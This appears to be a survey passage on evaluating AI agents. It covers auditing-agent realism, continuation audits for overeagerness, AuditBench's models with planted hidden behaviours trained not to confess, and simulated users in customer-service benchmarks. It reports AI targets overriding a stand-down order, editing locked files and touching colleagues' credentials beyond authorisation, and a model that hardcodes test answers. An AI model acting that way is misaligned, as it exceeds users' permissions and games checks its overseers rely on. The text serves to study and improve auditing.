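They also traced the lost adherence to GPT-5.5's role as critic. GPT-5.5 had been the target, the critic and the model that chose between drafts, so they replaced it with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time. Adherence recovered only when Opus was the critic. GPT-5.5's criticism mentioned the test's specific goal about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus. The experiment used only ten seeds, chosen because adherence had dropped on them, but it shows how replacing the model in one role at a time can identify the source of an error.

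The more realistic audits found more concerning behaviour in Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 but less in GPT-5.5. To check whether the targets had faced different tests, a judge rated the auditor's text on eight characteristics, such as pressure and harmful intent, without seeing the target's replies. The audits had changed in similar ways for all three targets. The more realistic ones were less direct, put less pressure on the target and took longer to reach the harmful request. Ahlqvist and colleagues conclude that the opposite results came from differences in how the targets responded.

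Individual transcripts show that this separation is imperfect. In one scenario, the target monitors a power station and can alert the regulator. In the original audit, GPT-5.5 overrode an order to stand down and sent a second alert. In the more realistic version, nobody gave it such an order, and it behaved with restraint. Sonnet 4.6's realistic version did build up to an emergency, and Sonnet alerted the regulator. The auditor adapts to each target's responses, so the tests can differ even when their averages are similar.

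More attempts do not guarantee better tests either. When the researchers let the auditor rewind and continue for many more turns, average seed adherence fell from at least 0.85 on the first branch to about 0.5 or less from the fourth branch onwards. An evaluator who reports the worst behaviour on any branch may therefore be reporting behaviour that the seed was not meant to test. The adherence scores also need checking, because the researchers compared their evaluation-awareness judges with human ratings of 65 transcripts but had no human ratings of adherence.

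### Continuing real sessions

Giving the auditor less to invent also reduces its influence. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) starts from 100 real coding sessions in the public SWE-Chat collection. In a *continuation audit*, a model chooses a natural place to cut the session. The target then takes over as the coding assistant for up to three exchanges, while the auditor writes the user's messages and the tool results. The judge reads the whole transcript but scores only what happens after the cut.

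Lim and Neo tested three targets for *overeagerness*, meaning actions beyond what the user authorised, in three scenarios. In the first, the user asks only questions and the target should not edit anything. In the second, the target's login fails and a colleague's credentials are nearby. In the third, the target needs to edit a file that is locked. They ran 100 audits of each target in each scenario, 900 in total.

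In a sample of 90 audits, the realism win rate was 0.42. The original sessions scored 0.43 against the same collection of real transcripts, so 0.43 is a better baseline than the theoretical 0.50. Audits the auditor invented from scratch scored 0.29. In the full set, the targets expressed possible suspicion in 5 of 900 audits, compared with 1 of the 100 real sessions.

The win rate may overstate the auditor's performance, because the judge also saw the genuine beginning of each session, which could make a poor continuation seem more realistic. Differences between sessions explained 92% of the variation in the audits' win rates, and the 90 audits came from only ten sessions.

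The scenarios affected the results much more than the targets did. Depending on the target, the rate of misbehaviour was 1% to 6% with the colleague's credentials, 6% to 31% with questions and 87% to 94% with the locked file. But a locked file is ambiguous, because an assistant might think the lock is a mistake that it should fix. Lim and Neo repeated these audits with a written rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. The rate fell to zero for GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro but to 13% for Kimi K3, an important difference that an evaluator would have missed without the rule.

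The low rate with the colleague's credentials could be falsely reassuring. In some of these audits, the target never ran a command that would have revealed the credentials, and the auditor did not make sure it saw them. Lim and Neo suggest scoring the quality of the audit as well as the target's behaviour. The targets might also have noticed that they had not written the earlier replies, which all came from Claude models. The scan for evaluation awareness did not cover this.

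### Planted behaviours in AuditBench

Even with better scenarios, when an audit finds nothing, the target may have no fault or the auditor may have missed it. To address this, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a large planted-answer test in *AuditBench*, training 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version withholds information when users might harm animals, and another praises the work of Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

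Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training models on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. They report that before this step, models trained on documents admitted their behaviour in about 51% of tests, and those trained on conversations in about 9%. The more effective method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%. All 56 models still showed their planted behaviour more often than the original Llama did.

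An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then tried to discover each planted behaviour. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one additional tool. After each investigation it submitted up to ten predictions, and the investigation succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The agent investigated every model 16 times in each configuration.

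Three of the tools change how the target produces text. *Text completion* has it continue raw text outside a conversation, *user sampling* has it write the user's next message, and *prefilling* supplies the start of its answer. In the *assisted* versions, another model writes many varied inputs for the tool. These are some of the success rates:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
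| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without assistance | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

### Why an agent can miss what its tools reveal

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by asking a judge whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three reasons for it.

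Auditing agents underuse good tools. The agent given an unassisted text-completion tool never used it in two-thirds of runs. It succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the assisted version reliably revealed in document-trained models. When the agent used prefilling, it often supplied words that the target would probably have written anyway.

Noisy tools also distract agents. The Petri summaries came from Petri's standard seeds, many of which concern sabotage and have little to do with the planted behaviours. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of those with the summaries asked about ideas from them, such as self-preservation. Altering activations to encourage honesty made some targets admit to faults they did not have, and the agent then followed these false leads.

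The agent may miss the right hypothesis even when it has relevant evidence. One model had learned to *hardcode* test cases, writing programs that return the expected answers without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the Petri summaries described a target that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

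Each reason needs a different fix. A developer who saw only the final success rate might discard a useful tool when the agent needed better instructions for using it.

### Nothing there or not found

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so an unsuccessful run means that the agent missed something. This gives a detection rate $d$, which evaluators can use to interpret an audit of a new model. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the audit, that the new model has a particular behaviour. If the agent never reports that behaviour when it is absent, the probability after an audit that finds nothing is

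$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)}$$

With chat alone, the agent found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs, so $d$ is about 0.94. If the behaviour had a 50% chance of being present before the audit, finding nothing lowers that to about 6%. The agent found one model's hidden bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs, so finding nothing there lowers the probability only from 50% to 48%.

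With the right tool, the same negative result can be informative. On the same model, the agent found the bias in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 of 16 with assisted text completion. At the latter success rate, an audit that finds nothing would again lower the probability to about 6%. An overall average hides these differences. For example, the Petri summaries raised successful runs from 17 to 41 of 64 for a behaviour called "defer to users", but reduced them from 60 to 37 for animal welfare.

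These calculations assume that the agent raises no false alarms, but AuditBench's success rate doesn't measure them. An agent that always included flattery among its ten predictions would succeed on every model trained to flatter. To measure false alarms, evaluators could run the agent on the original Llama and count how often it predicts each of the 14 behaviours. They could also score its predictions for each model against the behaviours of other models, much as Chen did by shuffling explanations of features.

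### How planted behaviour may differ from natural behaviour

The detection rate applies to a new model only if that model's faults are about as hard to find as the planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal representations. A fault that arose gradually during ordinary training might be more diffuse and harder to find. The same caution applies to the motive planted in the test of natural language autoencoders.

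The training material can also make the behaviour easier to find. User sampling exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic because the model had trained on conversations with users who said they worked there, and it wrote similar messages. A bias that arose naturally might not leave this clue. Text completion worked best on models trained on documents, which had learned about their behaviour from the same kind of raw text that the tool gives them to continue. The assisted version succeeded in more than 80% of runs on these models.

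Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations and given the stronger training, and on those models no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The original Llama also has faults. If an agent finds one of these real faults but does not name the planted behaviour, AuditBench counts the run as a failure. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which kind of training best represents future models, so they recommend testing auditing tools on models trained in many ways.

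## Simulated users who change an agent's score

An auditing agent plays the user to expose faults in its target. In benchmarks for customer-service agents, a model plays the user only to give the agent a customer to serve. This *simulated user* is the generator, because it controls what information the agent gets and when. If it loses track of its goal or reveals too much, the agent's score can change even if the agent stays the same.

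### How τ-bench scores an agent

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a widely used benchmark of this kind, with 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. A task runs as follows:

1. The simulated user receives a private instruction. In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If the shop allows only one of the two, Davis wants whichever saves more money, and wants to know both amounts.
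2. The agent receives the shop's policy and tools for reading and changing its database. It can't see the instruction, so it has to ask questions.
3. The two exchange messages until the simulated user sends a stop signal.
4. A program compares the final database with the only correct outcome, and checks that the agent's messages contain the required information (here, the amounts 54.04 and 41.64).

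The reward is 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

If the simulated user chooses the exchange by mistake and the agent carries it out, the database ends up wrong and the agent scores 0. The program also does not check how the conversation reached its result. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can therefore earn a reward of 1 after breaking the rules, for example by making a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

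*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the user also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode on a simulated phone. Human reviewers checked the simulated user's behaviour in conversations where GPT-4.1 played both the user and the agent. The user made errors in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail ones and 16% of telecom ones. Errors that made success impossible occurred in 13%, 12% and 6%, respectively. Barres and colleagues classed the rest as benign because they did not prevent success, so an error that helped the agent would also count as benign.

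### One agent with seven simulated users

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured how much the simulated user affects an agent's score. It kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven models play the user in 375 telecom, airline, retail and banking tasks.

They also scored the users, much as Ahlqvist and colleagues scored auditing agents separately from their targets. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria for each task, based on the user's private instruction and the benchmark's general rules. One rule tells the user to wait until the agent asks for a piece of information. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the criteria, and Opus then graded each conversation without knowing which model had played the user. The *User Fidelity Score* is the share of conversations in which the user meets every criterion:

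$$\text{UFS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\prod_{j=1}^{m_i} \mathbf{1}\{c_{ij}\text{ passes}\}$$

Here $N$ is the number of conversations and $c_{ij}$ is criterion $j$ of the $m_i$ criteria that apply to conversation $i$. This standard is strict, since a user that meets each of six criteria 95% of the time, independently, scores only 0.74.

| Simulated user | Agent's mean reward | User's fidelity |
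|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.796 | 0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.784 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 0.779 | 0.612 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.737 | 0.845 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.720 | 0.759 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.720 | 0.752 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.644 | 0.599 |

The same agent scored from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on which model played the user. In retail, the range was 0.588 to 0.886. Each simulated user played each task only once, but with 114 retail tasks, a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. Someone who compared two agents' published scores without noticing that different models had played the user could easily mistake a gap of this size for a difference between the agents.

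An agent can earn a high reward even when the simulated user misbehaves. The agent scored higher with Qwen as the user than with Gemma 4 31B, although Qwen broke its instructions more than twice as often. The user violated at least one criterion in 24.4% of successful conversations. The published rates imply that about two-thirds of these conversations came from telecom, where roughly 43% of successful conversations had a violation, compared with 13% in the other three domains combined.

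This seems to contradict the 16% error rate that Barres and colleagues found in telecom. Part of the difference comes from the models playing the user. GPT-4.1 mini, the model most closely related to the one Barres and colleagues used, violated a criterion in 26% of telecom conversations, while Qwen did so in 75%. The rest could come from stricter criteria or from the judge.

### Why early disclosure barely changes the reward

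Jain and Sandhu compared the agent's success rate with and without each kind of fault, for the same user and domain. When the user abandoned or changed its goal, which they recorded 134 times, the success rate was about 52 percentage points lower on average. The user disclosed information early much more often, 480 times, but the average difference was only about 4 points. In more than half of those comparisons, the agent did better with early disclosure.

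In one telecom conversation, Qwen opened by giving the customer's name and phone number before the agent had asked for either. The agent no longer had to find out who was calling, but the reward was the same because the phone ended up in the same state either way. Among successful conversations, those in which the user disclosed information early averaged 1.06 fewer tool calls by the agent and 0.26 fewer questions than the others.

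The small effect on GPT-5.5's reward may not hold for other agents. Suppose that success in each of 100 tasks depends only on getting a delivery address from the user. Agent A remembers to ask for it in 95 tasks and agent B in 70. A scores 95% and B scores 70% if the user waits to be asked, but both score 100% if the user always volunteers the address. Early disclosure therefore adds 5 percentage points to A's score and 30 to B's, which removes the difference between them. An evaluator who tested only A would conclude that early disclosure has little effect.

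The effect of a simulated user volunteering information also depends on what makes the task hard. In a τ-bench task, the policy tells the agent to identify the customer, so a customer who volunteers a name saves the agent only a routine step. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) has 516 tasks in which the agent must ask the user about something that is missing, impossible or in need of approval, and much of the task is noticing that it needs to ask. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the success rate was 41.8% in the normal setting and 78.1% when the prompt already contained everything the user knew.

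Correcting a simulated user's behaviour can raise or lower the agent's score, so an evaluator can't assume that a faulty user always biases the score in the same direction. In *ARGUS*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the simulated user an explicit list of its remaining goals, which the user updates after each of the agent's messages. With a large Qwen3 model as both user and agent, the user's score for following its role rose from 73.1% to 91.3% in retail and from 75.1% to 87.0% in the airline domain. The agent's success rate rose from 50.4% to 64.4% in retail but fell from 47.2% to 42.4% in the airline domain.

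### Errors in the fidelity score

The fidelity score relies on a judge that makes mistakes. In telecom, the benchmark lists the changes the user must make on the phone, so Jain and Sandhu could check them with a program. The user missed a required action in 54 of 658 conversations. In 23 of those 54, Opus passed the user on every criterion, and in 20 it passed the user on a criterion directly relevant to the missing action.

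The judge therefore overlooked about 43% of the conversations with this fault. It may be better at detecting early disclosure, which is visible in the text, than missed actions, which a user can falsely claim to have taken. In one conversation, Gemma 4 26B told the agent that it was turning off airplane mode but never used the switch. Counting the missed actions would change the telecom fidelity scores by 0.009 to 0.070 but leave the users in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact scores. Opus also wrote the criteria it used to grade users, so misreading an instruction could affect both the criteria and the grades. One author checked ten complete tasks and 50 further criteria and judgements. Nobody has measured how often the judge reports violations that did not happen.

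### Comparison with people

The fidelity score measures how well a simulated user follows the benchmark's instructions, not how closely it resembles real customers, many of whom give their name before anyone asks. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people. They recruited 451 participants to play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

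The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. One of these models, GPT-4o, wrote messages of three words or fewer in only 1% of its turns, compared with 29% for people, and was polite about three times as often. In one task, a participant who identified himself with just "Daiki Johnson 80273" needed eight turns to return an air purifier, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and needed three.

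The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions rather than to greater realism. They also tried to make GPT-5 mini behave more like a person by telling it to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back. It became less polite and disclosed less at the start, as intended, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the agent's success rates moved further from those with people.

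Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, found a similar mismatch between style and results. With one method of generating personas, a classifier gave the simulated users an average probability of 0.89 of being human, but the agent succeeded only 27% of the time with them, compared with 61% with people. The method had been optimised on the same features that the classifier uses, which makes the 0.89 less impressive but does not change the gap in success rates.

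Participants in these studies were playing a role too, and their opinion of the result does not always show whether it was correct. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that received a reward of 0. The program may have rejected a reasonable alternative solution, or the customer may not have known that the agent had changed the wrong order.

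### Who caused the failures

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, examined where conversations go wrong. They used GPT-4o as the agent and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 retail tasks. They then read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, matched for task difficulty, and decided who was responsible:

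| Cause of failure | With people | With simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| The agent | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| User and agent together | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Something else | 2.2% | 8.9% |

In conversations with people, misunderstandings and incomplete answers caused more failures, so a developer might do better to improve how the agent checks what a customer means. A developer who looked only at the simulated conversations would conclude that the agent's own mistakes were the main problem. τ-bench records every failure in both columns as the agent's.

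Seshadri and colleagues also report that tests with simulated users underestimate the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks. They classed a task as hardest if the agent failed it in all five runs with simulated users. With American participants, the agent succeeded on these tasks 30.8% of the time. Part of this difference comes from how they chose the tasks, because an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail all five runs about a third of the time. New runs with simulated users would probably have produced some successes too.

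The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so no single simulated success rate can be right for both groups. This finding does not depend on those difficulty levels.

### Benchmarks that restrict the user

Changing the simulator affected scores less in *AppWorld-UL*. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the success rate was 39.2% when GPT-4.1 simulated the user, 44.5% when GPT-5 did and 41.8% when GPT-5.5 did. Chance could account for differences of this size on 516 tasks.

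The design leaves the simulated user little room to affect the result. For each task, Chen and colleagues wrote a short list of questions and answers containing exactly the information they had removed from the original instruction. The user replies only when the agent messages it. The user first decides whether the agent's question matches one on the list, and if it does, gives the corresponding answer in its own words. If nothing matches, it deflects, for example by telling the agent to decide for itself. It can't volunteer facts, change its goal or end the conversation. Chen and colleagues read 312 of its replies and found that only four were wrong.

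The telecom results in *UserProxyBench* partly fit this explanation. The phone's tools restrict what the user can do, and the agent's reward varied by 0.132 between users, less than half as much as in the retail or airline domains. But the tools did not stop users from talking too much, and most telecom rewards were close to the maximum, which also limits how much they can vary.

The choice of simulators may explain some of the stability in *AppWorld-UL*, because all three came from OpenAI and none was a small model. The simulated user also decides which listed question the agent has asked, which determines whether the agent gets credit for asking, so a simulator that misreads questions can lower the score directly. A user this restricted also can't be used to test how an agent copes with a customer who rambles, changes their mind or leaves.

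*BizAgentBench* (2026), a set of business tasks, also reports only small differences between simulators. It shows that a better prompt can remove some faults. With the original prompt, the simulated user sometimes approved several steps at once or kept using tools when it should have handed control back to the agent. These faults occurred in 4 of 50 tasks, and in none after the prompt specified the order of the customer's actions.

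Another precaution is to test several simulators before choosing one. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark based on τ-bench, compared candidates by how often they made any error and how often an error affected the result. With one agent, the Simulator it chose made errors in 62.8% of conversations, and errors that affected the result in 23.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol identified these errors, so the figures depend on its judgment, but they suggest that even the best available candidate can be a poor simulated user.

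Jain and Sandhu, Seshadri and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues each changed the user while keeping the same agent, so their comparisons do not show whether a different user would change which agent ranks first. Testing this requires running every agent with every simulated user.

### Adjusted success

An obvious correction is to ignore failures that were not the agent's fault. Kantharuban and Mueller calculate *adjusted success* this way. If $n_S$ is the number of successes and $n_A$ the number of failures caused by the agent, then

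$$\text{adjusted success} = \frac{n_S}{n_S + n_A}$$

The formula leaves out failures caused by the user or the test environment. In one example of a user-caused failure, the agent had changed a delivery address and asked whether it should also swap a speaker. The simulated user replied "yes" and sent the stop signal in the same message, so the agent never got a turn to make the swap.

The adjustment can reverse a comparison. GPT-5.2's raw success rate was 0.61 with people as users and 0.40 with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, given no special persona, as the user. After adjustment, the rates were 0.75 with people and 0.84 with Gemini.

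Neither comparison is necessarily right, because the adjustment removes different conversations from each group. Suppose an agent can solve 90% of 50 easy tasks and 30% of 50 hard ones, or 60% overall. The simulated user gets confused in 40 of the hard tasks, and all 40 fail. The agent solves 45 of the easy tasks and 3 of the remaining 10 hard ones, for a raw success rate of 48%. It caused only 12 of the failures, so its adjusted rate is 48/(48 + 12), or 80%. The raw rate is 12 points too low because it includes the failures the user caused, and the adjusted rate is 20 points too high because it excludes most of the hard tasks. Kantharuban and Mueller warn that the measure compares separately selected samples.

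The published figures let us calculate how much the excluded conversations could matter. With Gemini, failures caused by the agent made up about 8% of all conversations. If every excluded conversation would otherwise have failed, the agent's true success rate is 40%, and if every one would have succeeded, it is about 92%. The same calculation for people gives a range of 61% to 80%, which lies entirely inside the range for Gemini, so we can't tell from these results whether the agent does better with Gemini or with people.

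Adjusted success also treats the simulated user's mistakes unequally. It excludes conversations that failed because the user forgot its goal, but keeps those that succeeded because the user volunteered the answer.

The result also depends on who assigns the blame. Kantharuban and Mueller attribute 21% of the failures in conversations with people to the user, while Seshadri and colleagues attribute 62.2%. The two studies used different agents and participants. Kantharuban and Mueller also used human conversations collected by Zhou and colleagues, who had already removed those in which the participant played the role badly. A model assigned Kantharuban and Mueller's labels. A researcher corrected only one label in the last batch of 100 reviewed, but could see the model's label while deciding.

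The causes of some failures are hard to assign. Kantharuban and Mueller labeled the user as the cause of only 9% of the failures with Gemini, so most of the excluded failures fall under the environment category. That category includes conversations that reached the length limit, which a slow user or a slow agent could have caused.

Evaluators can avoid much of the selection problem by repeating a task whenever the simulated user breaks its instructions, until they have a valid conversation. They have to do this for successes as well as failures, and decide whether the user's behaviour was valid without seeing the reward. Every agent then faces the same mix of easy and hard tasks. If no simulated user can complete a task properly, evaluators can drop it for all agents.
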